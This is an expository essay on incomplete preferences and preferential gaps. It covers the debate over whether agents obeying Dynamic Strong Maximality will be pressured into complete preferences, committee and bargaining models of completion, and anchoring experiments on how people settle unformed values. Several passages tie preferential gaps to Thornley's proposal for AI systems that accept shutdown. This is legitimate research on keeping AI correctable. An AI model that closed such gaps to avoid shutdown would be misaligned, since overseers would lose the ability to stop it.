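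Petersen replies that trammelling means shrinking the set of permissible options, and that this set has not shrunk when the agent picks its plan. We also can't treat the agent as having complete preferences at that moment. Suppose it can have A, A+ or B, with a gap between B and both versions of A, and it picks B. If we infer that it strictly prefers B to A+, we may be wrong the next time, when it could pick A+ from the same three options. Inferring indifference fails the sweetening test, since an indifferent agent would choose B+ over A+, but this agent may still take A+. We have to recognise the gap to predict what the agent might choose from any set of options.

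Petersen's examples compare what the agent might do on separate occasions, whereas Wentworth is talking about how it behaves over one course of choices. The creature can illustrate both points. Suppose it knows that it will get four offers, and that each will let it take either one red ball or a number of blue ones. The numbers are 11, 12, 13 and 14. There are sixteen possible plans. If the creature took the red ball instead of 14 blue ones, and 11 blue ones instead of the red ball, it could have reversed those two choices and finished with three more blue balls and just as many red ones. Reasoning of this kind eliminates eleven of the plans. DSM permits the other five:

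| When it takes the red ball | Result | Weights that recommend the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 blue | 10 to 11 |
| Instead of 11 | 1 red, 39 blue | 11 to 12 |
| Instead of 11 or 12 | 2 red, 27 blue | 12 to 13 |
| Instead of 11, 12 or 13 | 3 red, 14 blue | 13 to 14 |
| Always | 4 red | 14 to 15 |

Wentworth is right that, whichever of these plans the creature follows, it will look as if it had an exact weight, and that an observer could narrow that weight down further with more finely spaced offers. He also suspected that the arguments for stable gaps depend on small decision trees, and expected the problem to matter less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen answered that his results assume nothing about a tree's size. The protection from loss holds regardless of size, but in this example a longer list of offers makes each course of behaviour look more complete.

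DSM nevertheless permits all five plans, whatever the order of the offers, and together the plans cover the creature's whole range of weights. The need to avoid losses explains why its choices fit some weight but not which one, because Petersen's rule lets the agent pick any permissible plan and doesn't specify how.

A further version of the example supports Wentworth more strongly. Petersen says that agents with and without gaps make wrong turns in the same class of situations when they don't know what is coming. Suppose the creature takes blue balls every time, finishes with 50, and then unexpectedly gets the same four offers again. All five plans are open to it again. If it now takes the red ball every time, it ends up with 4 red balls and 50 blue ones. A creature that had used a weight of 12.5 in both rounds would have 4 red and 54 blue, without having foreseen anything. Global-DSM doesn't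 prevent this loss, because it doesn't consider which new offers would have followed the results the creature passed up in the first round. An agent that expects such surprises has a reason to keep the same weight from one round to the next, but any weight in the range would work, including the one it happened to act on first.

### What an observer could infer

Wentworth then restated his question in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer would attribute to an agent from its choices. A DSM agent starts with one set of preferences, but its behaviour may reveal another. For Thornley's shutdown proposal, Wentworth wants a gap that shows in behaviour. The agent should never spend resources to move between two classes of outcome, but should spend them to do better within either class. No standard expected-utility maximiser behaves like this. His main crux is whether a DSM agent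 could behave this way without artificial limits on its abilities or on the richness of its environment.

Petersen replies that choices reveal little about preferences. Under uncertainty a choice also depends on the agent's beliefs, which leaves the observer with "one equation in two unknowns". Behaviour can reveal that a gap exists or that there is none, but a single pass by the creature through the four offers reveals neither. To find the gap, an observer would have to restart the creature and see it follow a different plan.

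Economists have the same difficulty with people. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) examines which kinds of choice data could in principle separate indifference from indecision. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro, 2025) considers an observer who can't control which sets of options people choose from. If the observer doesn't assume that preferences are complete, testing whether people's choices fit any preference at all becomes computationally hard.

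None of this answers Wentworth's question about shutdown. Petersen uses arbitrary choice as his test for a gap, and he agrees that arbitrary choice isn't what a shutdown design needs. Thornley's proposal adds further requirements, and Petersen said he had not yet formally characterised an agent that satisfies both these requirements and DSM. He was optimistic because his results on trammelling imply that the choice between the best options in different classes stays open.

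### Trading completions against each other

Another commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that a DSM agent is safe only because it already acts as if it had settled on a compromise among its completions. The commenter said an agent can notice that its preferences divide into separate rankings, and can gain resources by making trade-offs between them that leave it no worse off by any ranking. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment the agent would strictly prefer to what it would have done under DSM. He thinks there can't be one, because his results rule out any alternative that would predictably leave the agent better off by its own preferences.

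The commenter presented the sweetening tree as a series of trades. An agent that foresees the whole series must choose B over A at the first step, despite having no preference between them. Petersen answered that the agent may still finish with either B or A+, and that it has no reason to make one more likely than the other. The two claims are compatible, because DSM requires the first trade but leaves the final outcome open. The commenter then suggested breaking the tie by what the agent happened to own at the start. An agent that began with A would trade A for B and then B for A+, while one that began with B would keep it.

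According to Petersen, the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* assumes an agent that looks only at the next step and keeps its default option unless it strictly prefers another. An agent that plans ahead and follows DSM doesn't miss out on gains the way this agent does, so it doesn't need a deal to recover them.

Randomising brings DSM closer to a deal of this kind. The earlier agent, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, could take a mixed collection of 45 units of each good or go on to choose between two large prizes. DSM permits it to take the mixed collection, although that collection is not best at any single weight. That choice fits a completion only in the sense that some ranking puts the mixed collection first. If the agent can also commit to a fair coin toss between the prizes, DSM no longer permits the mixed collection. More generally, if an agent like this can randomise among its plans however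 it likes, every plan that DSM permits is best, or tied for best, at some weight in the agent's range.

So the commenter is right that an agent with enough options will act in a way that a compromise among its completions could produce. But every weight in the range recommends some plan that DSM permits, so the need to avoid losses doesn't determine which weight the agent acts on. Wentworth expects that if a group of subagents would trade until they acted as if they had more complete preferences, a single agent with the same gaps would commit itself to the same course, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

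## Bargaining and precommitment as routes to a completion

Wentworth compares an agent with gaps in its preferences to a group whose members must agree on every trade, so he expects such agents to commit themselves to closing those gaps. The comparison is also the best argument that pressure influences which completion the agent adopts, because the terms that suit every member depend on the offers the members expect.

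### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. A trader can't exploit the committee through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a trade that leaves a member worse off.

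Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences without cycles. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee prefers X to Y exactly when every member does. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has no other preferences among the four. One member could rank them A+, A, B+, B from best to worst, and the other B+, B, A+, A. The members agree only on the agent's two preferences. Each member's ranking is one of the agent's possible completions, so asking how the agent will complete its preferences amounts to asking how the members will settle their disagreements.

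Vetoes also make a committee's behaviour depend on its past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the traders are the committee's members. Two markets with the same prices may hold different portfolios because different traders have grown rich in each. Traders never just give their wealth to one another, so each market keeps the distribution its history produced. In 2019 Wentworth thought such a market wasted nothing, even though no utility function described it.

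### The pizza contract

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, later convinced Wentworth that a committee with vetoes does forgo gains. (Soares published a version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.) *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the revised argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and get these utilities from it:

| Topping | John | David |
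|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two people share a pizza, and several times someone offers to replace it with another chosen at random. They accept if both prefer the new pizza, and otherwise one of them vetoes the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The pair therefore has a preference gap between anchovy and mushroom, and the gap remains when pepperoni takes the place of mushroom.

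John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his own utility by 1 and raise David's by 2. David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his own utility by 1 and raise John's by 2. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Their joint ranking is then complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The two swaps needn't happen to the same pizza. Each man accepts a worse result on some occasions in return for a better one on others.

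### How the offers set the terms

Whether both men gain from the contract depends on which offers they expect. Suppose that over many pizzas they expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accept all 50, John gains 70 units and David loses 20, so David won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising. As soon as the two men sign, a random draw determines whether each gives up his veto. If John is certain to give his up and David has a 1/4 probability of doing so, they will accept 10 swaps of each kind on average. The number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each man gains 10 units.

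If the frequencies are reversed, so are the probabilities. John then gives up his veto with probability 1/4 and David is certain to give his up. The mix of offers therefore affects where anchovy ends up in the joint ranking:

| Chances to swap mushroom for anchovy | Chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni | John gives up his veto | David gives up his veto | Likeliest place for anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
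| 10 | 40 | Always | 1/4 of the time | Level with pepperoni |
| 25 | 25 | Always | Always | Between mushroom and pepperoni |
| 40 | 10 | 1/4 of the time | Always | Level with mushroom |

In the first row, David usually keeps his veto. The pair will then swap mushroom for anchovy or pepperoni, but won't swap either of those for the other, so anchovy and pepperoni are in effect tied.

These figures ignore knock-on effects. Accepting one swap changes which pizza the pair has when the next offer arrives, and so changes how many chances of each kind they get. A small example, with invented frequencies, takes this into account. John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. In 64 repetitions, they can expect these results:

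| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only David keeps his | Neither keeps his | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Under the randomised contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3. The only change from keeping both vetoes is that three mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas.

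Wentworth and Lorell argue that this method works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. (In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.) The expected frequency of C rises continuously with the probability of adding a preference for C over A, and falls continuously with the probability of adding one for B over C. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C more common than it was originally, lowering the first will return C to its original frequency. If it makes C less common, lowering the second will do so. The only remaining change is that B replaces some A. The method only works if the agent has some chance of getting the relevant offers, since a preference it never acts on changes nothing.

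If an agent's preferences contain no such trio, its options fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group, and it ranks the groups consistently. A utility function can then represent these preferences by giving each group a number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only such preferences are stable, because an agent with any other preferences could improve its prospects by signing a further contract.

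### What the members still have to settle

*Why Not Subagents?* doesn't establish which completion an agent will adopt when its preferences have many gaps at once. Wentworth and Lorell say that "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and that the agent will end up with dominated preferences only if the bargaining breaks down.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows how much this leaves open. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. For a committee, avoiding dominated strategies means choosing a Pareto optimal policy. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain that if the members share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

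w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ stay fixed.

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two members' expected utilities. If the agent can randomise among finitely many policies, the points fill a polygon. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. As the line moves towards higher utilities, the last points it touches in the polygon are the policies with the highest weighted sum. Every Pareto optimal policy is among these last points for some slope. Conversely, if both weights are positive, none of the last points can be dominated, because a policy that was better for one member and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

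This last step requires positive weights. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that an agent that gives one member no weight may pass up a gain for that member that would not harm the other. They also show that if the set of possible results has a curved edge, some Pareto optimal results do not maximise any sum with positive weights. The same limitation arises in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), which seeks approximate versions of Harsanyi's result. Che and colleagues cover these cases by maximising in several rounds. The agent might first do as well as possible for one member, then use the other member's interests to choose among the remaining policies, so even absolute priority for one member can be Pareto optimal.

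Here is how different weights would rank the three disputed pizzas:

| Weights, David to John | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 6 | 11 |

Anchovy comes first in the top row and last in the bottom row, but an agent that consistently followed either row would avoid dominated strategies.

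But John and David would both sign a contract only if it used certain weights. Suppose again that they expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If David's utility counts more than twice as much as John's, the best policy accepts every swap to anchovy and none to pepperoni, which leaves John worse off than he was with the vetoes. If it counts less than twice as much, the best policy accepts every swap to pepperoni, which leaves David worse off. Only a 2 to 1 ratio of David's weight to John's allows a Pareto optimal deal that benefits both, and at that ratio anchovy and pepperoni tie. If the frequencies are reversed, the only such ratio is 1 to 2, and anchovy ties with mushroom. With 25 chances of each kind, any ratio from 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1 allows such a deal.

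An uneven mix of offers can therefore determine the ranking of the pizzas. This is the clearest case of pressure selecting a completion, but it requires that each member can insist on doing at least as well as before. A single agent that only avoids dominated strategies could use any positive weights.

At a ratio of 2 to 1, anchovy and pepperoni tie, so the weighted sum doesn't determine how many of the 40 swaps to pepperoni the two men should accept. John gains if they accept more than 5, and David gains if they accept fewer than 20, so they still have something to bargain over. If they want equal gains, they will accept 10. Under Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, they accept 12.5 on average. A generalised version, which Che and colleagues also use, assigns each person a bargaining power. If John's share of the power is s, they accept 5 + 15s swaps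 on average, which can be anything between 5 and 20.

The research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that classic bargaining solutions require agents to coordinate on some notion of a fair deal. John and David both gain at 10 and at 12.5, so their wish to avoid waste doesn't determine which notion to use.

Side payments would settle more of the ranking. If each unit of utility were worth a dollar to both men, they would do best to accept all 50 swaps, because John would gain $70 and David would lose only $20. John could pay David anything between $20 and $70 and leave both better off. Whatever the payment, they would rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. The committee inside a single agent can rarely make such payments, because its members would need something they could transfer to each other.

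### Starting points and threats

In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth studied a similar problem in trade between two people. The contract curve is the set of divisions where neither trader can do better without making the other worse off. What the traders own at the start determines which part of the curve they would both accept, but not which point they will choose.

The starting pizza can matter in the same way. Suppose John and David can agree on any of the three disputed pizzas or on a lottery between them. If they start with mushroom, both would gain from switching to pepperoni, or to a lottery between pepperoni and anchovy in which the chance of anchovy is below one half. If they start with anchovy, David will refuse everything else, because it is his favourite of the three. Starting with mushroom is compatible with weights of up to 2 to 1 in David's favour, while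 starting with anchovy requires weights of at least 2 to 1. A pair that signed with anchovy could therefore complete its preferences differently from an otherwise identical pair that signed with mushroom.

The outcome also depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. In the example with 10 and 40 chances, suppose David threatens to stop sharing pizzas with John unless John signs a contract that accepts every swap to anchovy and none to pepperoni. If John would lose 15 units when the sharing stopped but only 10 by signing, he would rather sign. The pair could then rank anchovy above pepperoni, which John would otherwise have refused.

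A single agent that failed to agree on a commitment would carry on as before, so its fallback depends on how it chooses between options its preferences don't rank. An agent that keeps what it has in such cases has a different fallback from one that picks at random. Two agents with the same preferences and prospects may therefore find different commitments attractive.

### When the members have different beliefs

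Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no contract that both will sign. Suppose David expects 10 swaps to anchovy and 40 to pepperoni, while John expects 40 to anchovy and 10 to pepperoni. David will sign only if John is more than twice as likely as David to give up his veto, and John will sign only if David is more than twice as likely as John to give up his. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. If each man had the other's expectations, each would expect to gain 70 units from giving up both vetoes.

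Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows how an agent acting for people with different beliefs would settle such bets. In its example, which also appears in an earlier paper by Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

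If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights would make the robot act this way. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her share is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives her the whole cake if her share is above 2/3. Two options tie at exactly 1/3 and at exactly 2/3, but Critch and Russell find that breaking these ties by colour can't give both people 27.

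The robot instead has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the cake. The robot would follow the same policy if Alice's initial share of the weight were anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11, so the initial bargaining hardly matters in this case. Desai and colleagues find that over a longer series of observations, a Pareto optimal agent increasingly favours whoever predicts them better.

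This gives pressure against waste a predictable direction, because the better forecaster's goals come to dominate. But the advantage comes from having accurate beliefs, whatever goals accompany them. If Alice and Bob swapped utility functions and kept their beliefs, the robot would end up favouring the other set of goals. The mechanism also needs members who disagree about the facts. An agent with a single set of beliefs, whose preference gaps concern only its values, has no such bets to settle.

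### Who would close the gaps

John and David think ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade. Thornley, like Petersen, objects that an agent with foresight wouldn't need the contract. He adds that an agent too short-sighted to see that pepperoni was available won't notice that it missed anything, so it will feel no pressure to change.

Wentworth replied that an agent may think ahead and still not know which trades it will get. Thornley answered that the agent can assign each later offer a probability and treat its present choice as a gamble. In the example with three random offers, an agent that could compare plans in this way and randomise among them would already reject the plan that leaves it with mushroom pizza four times in 64, because it prefers the plan that does so once in 64. Dynamic Strong Maximality would forbid the first plan without any contract.

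Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David use foresight inconsistently, but think this is realistic when something else shapes the agent in advance. A designer, evolution or a training process could adjust the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. The agent wouldn't have to notice its losses, and its completion would depend on which offers that process took into account.

Thornley gives an example in which an agent faces one of two sequences, both starting with a choice between A and B. In the first sequence, choosing B would later let it get A+, so it goes wrong by taking A. In the second, choosing A would later let it get B+, so it goes wrong by taking B. The agent can't tell the sequences apart at the start. If they are equally likely, it goes wrong half the time however often it takes A, so a designer who wanted to prevent such mistakes would have no reason to make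 it favour either option. If the first sequence has a probability of 0.6, making the agent always take B reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.4.

Thornley adds that the designer might have good reason not to do this. Always taking B also changes how often the agent ends up with each good, and a lower risk of a dominated result may not be worth that change. Giving the agent foresight would remove more of the risk. And a designer who wants an AI system to accept being shut down may want to keep the gaps in its preferences.

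Even members who would gain from a contract may not be able to make one. Other writers on this topic compare the vetoes to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating even though both would gain from cooperation. Suppose one member of an agent values A at $10 more than B, and the other values B at $10 more than A. The agent is equally likely to start with A and get an offer of B plus a dollar, or to start with B and get an offer of A plus a dollar. The first member's expected payoffs, measured from getting plain B, are as follows:

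| | Second member keeps its veto | Second member gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| First member keeps its veto | $5 | $10.50 |
| First member gives it up | $0.50 | $6 |

The second member's payoffs are the mirror image. Each does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, so they end up with $5 each instead of $6. A binding contract would solve the problem. Without one, members that trust or resemble each other are more likely to cooperate, which suggests that agents whose parts have similar aims are more likely to close their gaps.

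Some gaps may also keep an agent from trading away things it would be sorry to lose. Before having a child, a man might have no preference between the children he could have. Once he has a daughter, he wouldn't exchange her for another child and a dollar. If he had committed in advance to being indifferent, so as not to miss such gains, he would make the exchange. He has good reason to reject that commitment, because the gains it offers don't account for the attachment he will come to have.

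### Whether agents without gaps are simpler

Some of Thornley's and Petersen's critics argue that agents without preferential gaps are simpler to build. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality has to keep track of what it could have had earlier, which an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to do. Anyone who can build an agent with gaps can presumably turn it into an expected-utility maximiser by adding a tie-breaking function. On this view, designers and training processes will tend to produce agents with complete preferences even if gaps don't put an agent at a disadvantage.

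The claim is plausible for an engineer who has no use for gaps, but nobody in this exchange measured how hard either kind of agent is to build. A conjecture in Wentworth's comments on *Why Subagents?* may count against the claim. He proposed that evolution can improve a committee more easily than most other designs, because changing a committee's members never introduces cycles, while a small change to another design often would. If so, evolution may often start from committees, whose members would still need to reach an agreement.

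Simplicity would select a particular completion only if some weights were simpler than others. Equal weights are an obvious candidate, but which weights count as equal depends on the units of utility. If we doubled all of John's utilities, they would represent his preferences just as well, but equal weights would then rank anchovy level with mushroom instead of above it.

One of the critics adds that the choice of tie-breaker probably won't matter much, because the agent was already close to indifferent. That is reasonable for narrow gaps, but not for one as wide as that between preserving forests and composing music.

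## Experiments on how people settle unformed preferences

People sometimes have to put an exact price on something they have never valued before. Experimenters can change an irrelevant detail to see whether the price changes, then ask for more prices to see whether they are consistent with each other. If the prices are consistent but their level depends on the irrelevant detail, then people's preferences can be coherent and still have arbitrary content.

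### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), report six experiments on how people settle unformed preferences. In the first, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

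Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues explain this in terms of price ranges. Suppose a student would consider any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. Her social security number ends in 25, and for whatever reason she says she would buy the ordinary wine for $25. She now has to price the better wine above $25 to be consistent. Someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice reflected no earlier preference. This is an example of trammelling in a person, and the social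 security number helps determine which preferences she ends up with.

The students may not have known what the products cost in shops, so four of the other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. Participants heard a sample before pricing it. In one experiment with 132 people, one group first considered whether they would hear the noise again for 10 cents, a second considered the same for 50 cents, and a third got no such question. They all then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and received the drawn price, so participants did best by naming their true minimum.

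The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups raised their price by similar proportions when the noise lasted longer. The difference between the groups did not shrink over nine rounds.

The order of the offers mattered too. In an experiment with longer noises and 90 students, half priced the shortest noise first and half the longest. On average, they asked for:

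| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each group's prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, but the group that started with the shortest noise asked for about $2 more at every length. Ariely and colleagues suggest that both groups began near an arbitrary figure and adjusted up or down from it. The order of the offers therefore influenced which consistent set of prices people ended up with.

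These experiments did not test for preferential gaps. Participants had to name one exact price, so anyone with a gap would have had to hide it. In the experiment with 132 people, the computer queried anyone who would not both refuse five cents less than that price and accept five cents more. The experiments also contained no pressure against exploitation. The payment rule penalised people for misreporting a definite minimum, but someone content with anything from 30 to 70 cents lost nothing by naming either figure.

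The coherence was also narrow. The number that shifted people's prices for the noise had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked it among other nuisances, such as missing a bus, or on whether they preferred it to having a finger squeezed in a vise. This mismatch could make someone exploitable. Suppose she prefers the noise to the vise, but would demand 70 cents to hear the noise and only 50 to endure the vise, and would pay those same amounts to avoid them. A trader could pay her 50 cents to accept the vise, charge her a cent to switch to the noise, and charge her 70 cents to cancel it, leaving her 21 cents poorer. The experiments included no such trader, so they don't show whether the threat of exploitation would have led people to make their prices and preferences agree, or which they would have changed.

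### How well the effect replicates

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, the gap was 50%. The effect in Bologna was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71), compared with the paper's estimate of 0.94 (0.50 to 1.38) for the original. Both studies capped extreme answers, and without the cap the Bologna groups hardly differed (27.9 and 27.8 cents).

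In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that these results were entirely consistent with the original and should not be read as a failure to replicate. The intervals do overlap, and Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one small experiment. Their result suggests that the original study overestimated the effect, but it doesn't show that there is no effect.

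In a larger experiment, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, used a different source for the number. They had 316 students in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. The students said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the least they would accept for it. This minimum averaged €6.07 for students with high rolls and €5.79 for those with low rolls, a 5% difference that could easily be chance. The minimum rose by about two cents for each extra euro in the rolled price, with a confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents.

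Ioannidis and colleagues then combined the results of 19 studies in which people's answers had real consequences. The number had no effect on average when participants could plainly see that it was random, but a sizable effect when it was informative or participants might have thought it was. Participants might have thought this of social security numbers, since about a third of those in an earlier study believed theirs was informative. The same is true of the random prices in two sets of studies from 2019, because participants knew that the price was random but not that it was unrelated to the product's true price. One of these, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka's *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found that people with high numbers offered about 30% more.

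The wider literature partly supports these findings. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effects of irrelevant numbers on judgments of all kinds. The average effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, and remained large after they allowed for publication bias. But they found evidence that the effect was weaker or absent when the numbers were random or when participants had money at stake.

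If an irrelevant number affects people only because it looks like information, the participants had tentative gaps and filled them with a bad inference. An ideal agent would not make that inference, so its preferences would not depend on such numbers. One result from *Coherent Arbitrariness* doesn't fit this explanation well. Forty-four students priced three different noises, after considering payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three figures, so their order should not have mattered to someone who treated them purely as information. But the students who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who started at 10 asked for 45. There are also few clean tests with random numbers, and only one, with 108 participants, used an unfamiliar good.

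The die's lack of effect also doesn't show that people had exact prices in mind beforehand. The Amsterdam students' prices differed from their trading group's average by about €2, which could be due to stable differences in taste, noise, or arbitrary picks from a range.

### What a market can correct

Economists often expect such anomalies to disappear when people trade repeatedly, because mistakes cost money. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) gives two reasons they might. Traders may be learning to act on preferences they had all along, or, according to the shaping hypothesis, the prices they see may be changing their preferences.

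In the *Coherent Arbitrariness* auction, groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, bids converged within seven of the eight groups, but this did not remove the effect of the starting figure. For a minute of noise, bids averaged $2.11 in groups that had started with a figure of $1 and 67 cents in groups that had started with 10 cents. Everyone in a group had seen the same starting figure, so watching the others only reinforced its effect.

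Learning and shaping are hard to separate because both can move a trader's asking price towards the market price. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £5 to its owner, who asks for £7 when the market price is £6. She doesn't sell, and misses a gain of £1. If she asks for less next time, she may be correcting her mistake or following the market. But if the market price is £9, she sells at £9 whether she asks for £5 or £7, so she has no reason to correct her asking price.

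Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested whether people's valuations follow market prices because people learn from losses or because the price itself influences them. Their 204 participants sold lottery tickets in small groups over eight rounds, at the median of the prices they named. Before trading began, one treatment influenced what price people expected. Another exposed some traders to prices so favourable, or so unfavourable, that misjudging their own valuation lost them no money. If their valuations still followed the price, learning from losses couldn't explain it. The researchers then put traders whose valuations had moved the same way into one market, where misjudgments could again lose them money.

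Valuations followed the uninformative prices in both treatments. Costly mistakes sometimes weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, and in some circumstances market experience strengthened it. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that valuations differed by 19%, or about 0.19 standard deviations, between high and low price cues. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but that irrelevant prices can influence them.

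They assume for simplicity that each trader has one true value, and note that the market can discipline imprecise preferences too. A seller might have no preference between her ticket and any amount from £4 to £6. If she asks for £7 and the price is £6.50, she misses a sale she would have preferred to make. But if the price is £5, she may ask for £4.50 and sell, or ask for £5.50 and keep the ticket, and neither result is worse by her own standards. The market therefore penalises asking prices outside her range, but other influences, including the last price she saw, determine which price she chooses within it. More rounds wouldn't change this, so it also applies to agents that trade far more than students do. Whether observed prices would influence an artificial agent depends on how it works, and the experiment offers no evidence on that.

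The wine experiment in Amsterdam also had students trade in groups of two or eight. After trading, the average distance between a student's price and the group's original average had fallen from €2.06 to €1.64, and students in the larger groups gave less weight to their own first valuation. But because shops sell wine, the students may have used other people's bids to estimate its retail price, which would be sensible if they didn't know it. Isoni and colleagues used lottery tickets that exist only in the laboratory, which largely rules out that explanation and makes their result better evidence of shaping.

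Markets don't always remove inconsistencies that a trader could exploit. In *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (2009), Loomes and colleagues found that repeated trading reduced the difference between people's buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. A trader could build a money pump from such a reversal, but a market where people only buy and sell at the going price need not contain a money pump.

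### Coming to like what one chose

Prices are only one way of settling a preference. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household items, let them choose one of two as a gift, and had them rate the items again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated this free-choice experiment for decades and usually took the result to show that people reduce the discomfort of a difficult choice by changing their preferences to match it.

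Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same result would occur even if preferences never changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but her ratings are noisy and she rates both 5. Given the choice, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. Her next ratings will on average be 6 and 4. The difference grows by two points although her liking stayed the same, because her choice carried information that her first ratings lacked. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some participants rate the items twice before choosing. Ratings of the items they later chose had already risen before they made the choice.

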